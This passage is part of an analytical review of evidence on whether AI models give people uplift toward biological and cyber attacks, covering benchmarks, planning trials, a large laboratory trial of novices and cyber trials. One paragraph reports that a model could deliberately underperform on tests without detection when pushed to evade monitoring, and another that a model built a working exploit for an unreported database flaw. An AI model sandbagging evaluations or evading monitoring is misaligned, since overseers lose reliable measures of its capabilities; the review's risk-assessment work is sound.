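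The outside tester Irregular went further and looked for flaws that nobody had reported. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found one in a widely used database system and developed a working attack on it. Memorized training data cannot easily explain this result, because no answer had been published. The result is also much closer to real harm than any question about biology, because the flaw was in software that people use.

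### From a score to a risk

There is no accepted way to convert a VCT score into a probability of attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the research, focusing mainly on what biosecurity tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists understanding how advances in AI translate into actual risk among the organisation's tasks for 2026.

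A novice may solve fewer problems with a model than its test score suggests, partly because test questions describe the problem clearly and include the relevant details. In practice, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge the reply and carry out the advice. Suppose the model gives the right answer 54% of the time, and a novice has a 50% chance of describing the problem well enough and a 50% chance of applying the answer correctly. The novice would then solve the problem about 14% of the time (0.54 × 0.5 × 0.5). A trained person with a 90% chance at each of those two steps would solve it about 44% of the time using the same model.

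These numbers are hypothetical, but in Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI did worse than the models alone. Benchmarks can also underestimate what a person can do with a model, because most allow one answer per question, whereas a person can ask follow-up questions, send a photograph or consult a second model. Users have less to do in cyber misuse, where an agent can do most of the work.

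Ho and Berg also point out that written biology tests cannot measure physical skill and barely cover access to a laboratory and equipment. They suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of physical skill, because virologists do not treat it as clearly more important than other obstacles, but another written test could not settle this.

Cyber tests have an equivalent gap, because a simulated network usually has no defenders who would notice an intruder, close the way in and call for help. An agent can act conspicuously there without being stopped, while the same behaviour in a well-run company might get it caught within minutes. Finishing a range is therefore better evidence about poorly defended targets, such as a small business with no security staff, than about a bank. Attackers with few resources may well be satisfied with poorly defended targets.

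Test scores can also understate what a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in experiments that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected. The institute has found no model underperforming deliberately without being prompted to, but Astra's results make that finding a little less reassuring.

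Outsiders often cannot check how well a developer handled these problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed developers' reports against STREAM, a framework for what developers should disclose about such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA result, some only partly.

### Tests as early warning

AI Frontiers estimates that the top virology programmes have produced a few hundred virologists. Citing the VCT, it argues that if hundreds of millions of people can get the same skills from a chatbot, the risk of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude. This conclusion follows only if an ordinary user with a model gains a virologist's abilities, and the VCT did not test any ordinary users.

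The article's argument about timing is stronger. To block dangerous requests, a developer has to define them, collect training examples, and build and test filters, and this can take months. If it waits for proof that novices can do harm before starting, the model will be in public use throughout that time. Trials with people are also slow, and Hong and colleagues' results on mid-2025 models came out in 2026, when newer models were already available. Developers can use a benchmark to get a rough answer before release.

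For that purpose, a test does not have to predict how many attacks will happen. A low score is good evidence of low risk if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help much with the work. A high score is ambiguous. Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that the tests did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons with a model's help. They still found Anthropic largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests could no longer rule out that possibility.

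Once every leading model passes a test, however, the test gives no further warning. If another model outscores all the virologists on the VCT, developers learn very little that they didn't already know in April 2026. Models can still improve on World-Class Bio and the longer protocol questions in LABBench2, but they will probably reach top scores on those too, and neither test involves a novice or a laboratory. Cyber tests are easier to make harder, because testers can build a more difficult network, add defenders and see whether the agent still gets through.

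## Trials in which people planned or answered questions in biology

In most trials of uplift in biology, participants write plans or laboratory protocols, or answer difficult questions, without handling biological material. Two trials published in 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from AI, but later ones found large gains.

### The two trials of 2024

The first trial was a role-playing exercise at RAND, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack on paper. In each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The suggested line-up was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew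 language models, so the teams were not made up of novices.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

Viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula lowers the score of a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability of 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

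The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a model averaged 3.30. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in average scores at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better.

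Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on one of the same scenarios. Two had little experience with biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Its score did not go through the final round of judging, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature and conclude that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model. The two inexperienced teams most resembled low-resource actors, but it is unclear whether the model helped them because no equally inexperienced team worked without one.

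OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 100 people who worked alone. Fifty had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. They all answered five research questions, one for each stage of making a biological threat, and experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

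On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI warns that this increase may partly reflect the length of the model's answers, since people who search the web do not write down everything they find. The model did not save time.

None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Such a correction is standard because twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold can be expected to produce about one false alarm. It also makes real effects harder to detect, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant as the only comparison. The company argues that the usual statistical standards are a poor fit for this kind of test because a missed danger may do far more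 harm than a false alarm.

Walsh (2024) advised readers to treat both trials as a guide to better research, not as conclusive. That was sensible, because neither trial could reliably detect a modest benefit. The trials did show that the models of 2023 fell well short of turning ordinary users into competent planners. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since biological terrorism has remained rare, OpenAI suspected that the main obstacles were laboratory access and expertise.

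### Novices with the models of 2025

In a trial released in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave novices newer models and much more time than OpenAI did. Six of the eight task sets were written questions, including the VCT and part of LAB-Bench, and the other two were longer problems in coding and experimental design. Participants had at least an hour and a half for each written question and up to 13 hours for the longest problem.

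Participants with AI access could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also had Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it.

Ten people from fields such as English, psychology and film answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI, which helped to separate the effect of the models from differences in ability. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds worked on the longer problems, each either with or without AI.

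Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% without AI. On a test about handling human pathogens, they averaged 41.3%, compared with 10.4%. The largest gap was on one of the coding tasks, where the average score was 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without.

The paper's headline odds ratio of 4.16 has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. If we treat the control group's adjusted accuracy of about 5% as exact, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% for novices with AI, whose average was just over 17%. Even at the upper end, they would get nearly three-quarters of the answers wrong.

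The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, which its author drafted with the help of AI, criticises the headline figure for this reason. The objection is fair, but the questions were very hard, and specialists did not score well either. The relative gain would also grow over several steps. Three independent correct answers in a row would be about 39 times as likely with AI (0.17³ ÷ 0.05³), though the chance with AI would still be only about 0.5%.

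### Experts, novices and models alone

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the VCT, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the virologists 22.2%. The experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, so the comparison does not show that a novice with AI would beat an expert given the same time.

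The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, a model alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Many novices therefore had access to a better answer than the one they submitted.

Part of the explanation may be that they did not know when to trust the models. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice could do well on a written test by copying a model's answers, but doing the same in a laboratory would mean carrying out the model's mistakes too. Participants with AI were also overconfident. They were right about 45% of the time when they reported being 100% sure.

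On one set of questions, a broad exam called Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which could also explain the result. The organisers stopped collecting data for that set early, so this result deserves little weight.

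The longest problem set, a multi-part virology exercise, was the only one on which AI did not help. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which removed much of the searching that a model might have done for them. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. The result is too unclear to prove that AI fails to help with long tasks, but it suggests that novices gain less from a model once they have the right document.

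### How little refusals mattered

The models in this trial were public versions with their safeguards on. Even so, 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past those safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduced misuse in realistic conditions.

According to *Novice Uplift?*, most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger a refusal, and only the long virology problem was dual use. The second claim is too strong, because one of the sets was about work with human pathogens, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about especially dangerous pathogens. But the general point is sound, because a safeguard that lets someone answer an exam question may still block a request for help with a weapon.

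The 89.6% figure is also less reliable than it seems. It comes mostly from software that searched participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, so a person who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. The same analysis found "LLM refusal" in the comments of 22% of control participants, who had no models to use, so the label was either unreliable or covered something other than refusals by models. The trial is good evidence that refusals did not stop novices from doing better on these tasks, but weak evidence about how the same models would respond to someone planning an attack.

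### Writing a workable protocol

An attacker would need to do much more than answer multiple-choice questions. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a full protocol for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 is also an odds ratio, so the AI group was less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, which is 3.4 times the rate. If 40% of the internet group succeeded, about 76% of the AI group would have, which is less than twice the rate. The institute's report gives neither the success rates nor the number of participants.

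Still, the lower end of the interval is well above 1, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. It is probably more relevant to misuse than a test score would be, because a protocol has to contain every essential component in a usable form. It conflicts with the RAND exercise, where teams with a model planned no better than teams without one, although writing a laboratory protocol is a much narrower task than planning a whole attack.

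### The developers' own trials

Anthropic has run planning trials before releasing several of its models. In one from early 2025, novices with a model wrote somewhat better plans than novices without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in work on acquiring biological weapons. That finding was one reason the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier uplift studies had few participants, sometimes only 8 to 10.

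Anthropic's later trials had participants with more training. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level training did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. The ratio alone does not show how well either group did.

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by comparing PhD-level biologists who planned a catastrophic scenario with and without AI. Those with the model earned 0.64 of the available marks on average, compared with 0.37 for the internet-only group. The difference was statistically significant, even though the trial had only 33 participants. None of the plans was fully viable. A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a fatal error, so the scores are not probabilities of success.

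These results show that recent models can help trained biologists to plan, which is relevant to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and to the person described earlier who is skilled at every stage but one. They do not show that models can help someone with no training to do the same. The experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1 described earlier do not measure uplift either, because they record opinions and not what the same people would have done without the model.

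| Models | Who took part | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed models of 2023 | Teams of researchers | 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, not significant |
| GPT-4, without refusals | Biologists with PhDs | 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale, not significant |
| GPT-4, standard version | Students with some biology | 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale, not significant |
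| Several models of 2025 | Novices | Accuracy of over 17%, up from about 5% |
| Unnamed leading models | Non-experts | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level biologists | 1.97 times the internet-only result |
| Claude Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists | 0.64 of the marks, up from 0.37 |

### Why the results differ

The most important reason is probably that models changed between 2023 and 2026. The RAND teams used models from the summer of 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute did not see a model write a feasible protocol by itself until late 2024.

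*Novice Uplift?* puts more weight on time, because some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had up to 13 hours. That explanation seems weak, since the RAND teams had up to 80 hours per person and showed no measurable gain, and all but 2 of OpenAI's 100 participants finished within their five hours.

Safeguards explain some of the difference. One of the two models in the RAND exercise refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other refused less often, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. In the OpenAI trial, the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard one. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because of their training, because their model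 refused less, or both. The trial cannot separate these explanations, so it is poor evidence that experts benefit more from AI than students do.

Grading can make the same improvement look large or small. Zhang and colleagues gave no credit on many questions unless the participant picked every correct statement and no wrong ones, so a novice who went from half right to nearly right on such a question gained nothing in the main score. A pass mark can make a small improvement look large. If half of a group would score 4 out of 10 on a protocol and the pass mark is 5, one extra point each would make that half pass. OpenAI's experts gained almost a full point on average, which OpenAI reported as a mild uplift.

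The number of participants affects both the chance of finding an effect and how far the result applies to other people. Zhang and colleagues collected many answers to written questions, which made their overall result statistically clear, but all the answers came from the same ten people. A different ten might have used the models much better or much worse. The RAND exercise included a wide range of people but collected only one plan from each team, which made an effect harder to detect.

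The trials from 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that models add something to an internet search. People disagree more about whether better answers and plans would lead to successful attacks, and RAND has published both sides. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult practical work, but one success in chemistry is little evidence of how many people would fail in biology. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it.

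## Trials in which novices worked in a laboratory

In a laboratory trial, novices have to produce something that works, such as living cells or a usable piece of DNA, and a scientist or an instrument checks it. Hong and colleagues found that earlier published studies of this kind were rare and had at most ten participants. Their trial had 153, so it provides most of what researchers know about uplift in practical biology.

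### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot study with Los Alamos staff, had ten participants. The organisers randomly assigned five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five to use the internet alone. Each participant had about three days and up to two attempts to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein.

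On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, the random split would still put at least three of the four successful people in the AI group about 26% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the model helped. After the second attempt, the AI group's total was four out of five. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two, one from each attempt. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, and someone working alone on a weapon could not count on that help.

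The pilot mainly tested how to run such a study. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, which repeatedly told them to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, although some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers concluded that people vary too much for studies like this to aim for statistical significance, and that it would be more useful to record in detail where each person gets stuck. Hong and colleagues did aim for statistical significance, with fifteen times as many participants.

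### How the 2025 trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. Participants, about four in five of them undergraduates, received an hourly wage and a bonus if they stayed to the end. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, partly funded the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

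An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could switch freely between the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which at the start included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and nobody could ask another person for technical help.

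Participants had five tasks. The first was pipetting (measuring out tiny amounts of liquid accurately). The next three, the "core" tasks, were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a virus. Together, the core tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. For safety, the organisers chose a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself and made sure that the products of the different tasks could not combine into anything dangerous.

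The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included things they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who checked their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code, and two couriers, who took no part in the assessment, mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over. The data analysts also wrote their analysis plan and software before unblinding, when they learned who had been in which group. These precautions make it unlikely that anyone's hopes for the result affected the scoring.

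### Four successes against five

The preregistered main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. The P-value is 0.759, so the result provides no evidence of uplift.

The result provides little evidence against uplift either. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the group's success rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio would have been 1.18, which would have looked like a modest benefit. A difference of two people out of 77 could easily be due to chance.

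The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore compatible with models reducing novices' chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks proved much harder than their pilot tests and the experts they consulted had suggested. At the 6.6% success rate they saw without AI, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

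We can learn more from the trial about the difference between the two rates than about their ratio. A standard 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. This excludes the gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for, but the interval for the ratio still includes the corresponding value of 2.15. People who had expected a big increase in the number of successful novices therefore had reason to lower their estimates of the risk, but they cannot tell from the trial whether AI doubles a small chance of success.

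### Results for each task

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks:

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only the result for cell culture came close to statistical significance, at 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The evidence is a little weaker than this P-value implies. The test looked only for a benefit, and one that also allowed for harm would give a P-value roughly twice as high. The researchers also tested four tasks in this way without correcting for the number of tests, reasoning that each task involved a different skill.

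However, participants with AI did better on several related measures. They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). Leaving out dropouts can distort a comparison if AI affects who drops out, but this analysis excluded almost equal numbers from the two groups, 13 with AI and 12 without. A modest benefit in cell culture is more likely than not, but these measures are not independent evidence because they all describe the same people doing the same task.

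The success rates also show that multiplying the chances of passing separate stages can be misleading. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed the core. If success at those two tasks were independent, about 2.9% of the AI group and 2.2% of the internet group would have completed the core, which would suggest some uplift. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, probably because much the same people succeeded at both tasks, as in the earlier example, where a capable minority accounts for most of the successes.

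### Estimates made after the trial

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results from all five tasks together, allowing for differences between people and between tasks. The model estimates that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The interval for the main outcome happens to have the same upper end, but it applies to the whole core rather than to a single typical task.

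A gain of 1.4 times on each of three independent tasks would multiply to about 2.7 times for all three. The researchers' estimate for completing the core is much lower, at 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This trial shows no sign that small gains on separate tasks compounded into a large one, but so few people completed the core that a compounding effect could easily have gone undetected.

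The researchers also divided four of the tasks, all except pipetting, into smaller steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps. Active Site's own summary, which seems to count the steps differently, gives 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the steps follow one another. A group that leads at the first step of a task will tend to lead at later ones, even if AI adds nothing after the start. A further analysis estimated the probability that AI helped people get further in each task at between 81% and 96%.

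The researchers planned only some of these analyses in advance:

| Measure | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% | Main outcome, registered before the trial |
| Reaching a partial milestone in each task | Higher in every task except virus production | Registered before the trial |
| Succeeding at cell culture | 68.8% against 55.3% | Planned before unblinding |
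| Time taken to succeed at cell culture | About six days less | Planned before unblinding, as exploratory |
| Success at a typical task | 1.42 times as likely | Devised after the results were known |
| Progress through the smaller steps | Ahead on 21 of 22 | Exploratory |

Among other changes during the trial, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They did this before unblinding, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

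The planned and exploratory analyses together suggest that models probably gave novices a modest benefit. But the claim that models helped novices get further in the tasks without finishing them rests mostly on the exploratory analyses, and another trial would have to confirm it.

### How the novices used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day. Some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture. The people who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture than the rest.

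Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment probably came more from the models than from the work.

This pattern could mean that the models could not have helped much more, or that the novices did not know how to get more help from them. Four hours of training before the trial may not have been enough. The second explanation would fit the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, where novices often did worse than the model they were using. If that explanation is correct, uplift could grow as people become more used to AI, even if the models stay the same.

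### How often people followed a plan that could not work

Molecular cloning was the one task on which the AI group did slightly worse. Participants first have to choose suitable materials and a method, which they can do entirely on a computer and without laboratory skill. One would expect a language model to be especially useful for this step.

According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so about four in five seemed to have failed in the laboratory work. This looked like strong evidence that the novices lacked practical skill.

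A later analysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), suggests otherwise. It examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of those also used a suitable method.

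| AI group, cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 (52%) were therefore following a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit, because the people who chose an unworkable plan might also have been less skilled at lab work.

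The 52% is the rate of bad plans, not the rate at which models gave bad advice. A novice could misunderstand a correct answer, ignore it or never ask the question. But the transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues think this may account for part of the low uplift. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that people with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the correct ones.

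These counts cover only the AI group, so they cannot be used to compare the quality of its members' choices with that of people who used the internet alone. They show that much of the failure came from planning, which better models could improve, and that less of it came from hands-on work than the original analysis implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know the right terms. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12.

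Even so, perfect advice on cloning would not have enabled most novices to complete the core tasks. Only about 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, a task for which the organisers supplied the DNA. If all of them had also succeeded at cloning, the group's overall success rate would have risen from 5.2% to about 18%. Better answers in a re-examination of old conversations are also only indirect evidence of what new participants would achieve.

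### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The Los Alamos researchers consider the need for practical skill one of the main barriers to biological weapons, and one that good written advice may not remove. The 2025 trial seems to support this, since more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, suitable materials and no need to hide their work.

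Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that biosecurity experts rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise a common failure, takes weeks to months, and only learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They think the simplest route to causing harm with biology requires only the basic skills, not an expert's judgement.

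Jia and colleagues point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter a biological engineering competition every year. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that someone working alone could do so, because most of these students have teachers who correct their mistakes, and those who complete a degree have had years to practise.

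The trial provides better evidence on people working alone, and it partly supports SecureBio. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the novices without AI taught themselves cell culture within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues describe this rate as much higher than they had anticipated, although the simulations they used to plan the trial assumed 53%. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such skills can only be learned in person from someone else. Instructional videos may have helped, since they can show movements that are difficult to describe in words.

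The pattern of uplift also suggests that models can help with more than book knowledge. The AI group had its largest lead in cell culture, a very practical task, and no lead in cloning, where success depended heavily on a decision made at a computer. This may be because cell culture is a routine procedure with many good written guides, so the models could give reliable instructions and participants could practise until they got it right. Cloning required a correct answer to a specific problem, which the models of 2025 often failed to give.

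The results for virus production fit the sceptics' view better. Most people who had learned to keep cells alive still failed to produce enough virus, with or without AI. The cause could be a lack of skill, poor choices or a lack of time, and the success rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these. A lack of time is a serious possibility, because the 156 hours of laboratory work amount to about four full-time weeks and participants could not study between sessions. On SecureBio's own scale, that is barely enough time to learn to carry out a whole procedure, whereas an attacker might be willing to spend a year on it.

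In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack. The organisers provided the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, especially cloning. They also chose a virus that is easier to make than some dangerous ones. Nobody had to combine the steps into one project, so even the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show that they could build a virus on their own from start to finish.

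The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much skill a dangerous outcome requires. The 2025 results don't settle that, but they weaken the most reassuring version of the tacit knowledge argument, which holds that novices cannot learn laboratory skills without a teacher. The results are consistent with the more modest claim that most people fail at complex laboratory work in their first few months. But if many of those failures begin with bad advice, this claim is less reassuring than it seems, because advice can improve much faster than manual skill.

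### The cost of running another trial

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues still describe trials with more advanced models as something for the future. The best laboratory evidence about uplift is therefore more than a year older than the models people now use.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has published lessons from the trial, written by a researcher who helped to run it. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is between the costs of two benchmarks, which METR puts at $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. METR also points out that models now tend to beat the experts on a new benchmark within months, which makes the benchmark worse value for money.

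Staff were harder to find than funding. Four people spent more than a year on the trial, including the time needed to test the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. AI companies released four leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and the results came out six months after the last session. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot wait for a trial like this.

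METR proposes running such trials about every six months, independently of any one model's release, to check whether the quicker tests are accurate. AI companies could share the cost, and adding another model to a trial would be fairly cheap. This arrangement suits hosted models, whose safeguards a developer can strengthen after a worrying result, but not open-weight ones.

Repeating the trial at the same size would not resolve the main uncertainty if success remained equally rare. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as in 2025, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same kind of test. Fewer could be enough if researchers gave participants more time or chose tasks that more of them could finish, but a shorter set of tasks would be a less realistic test of whether someone could complete a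 long project.

METR also wants trials with trained scientists, because the 2025 trial covers only the threat from novices. These would be harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. METR and AI Frontiers both advise developers to build safeguards before a trial reveals a danger.

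## Trials of novices attempting cyberattacks

Cyber trials are much easier to repeat than laboratory trials, so researchers can reuse the same tasks when new models appear, as RAND did in 2026. In May it published a trial in which chatbots gave people little measurable help with three simulated attacks, and in June it reported that agents had completed the same attacks almost unaided.

### What chatbots added in RAND's trial

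The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial because researchers knew little about how AI affects attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran it from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants in several skill tiers. Only half had access to AI. The available models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants used all of them as chatbots.

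Participants had eight hours to work on three "attack chains", practice exercises that each simulate a whole attack as a series of questions. The exercises covered network operations, weaknesses in operating systems, and finding and using flaws in software.

Most of the differences in completion rates between people with and without AI were small enough to be due to chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so completion rates on those chains are a poor test of uplift. A model could help people get halfway through a chain instead of failing at the first question, and the completion rate would not change.

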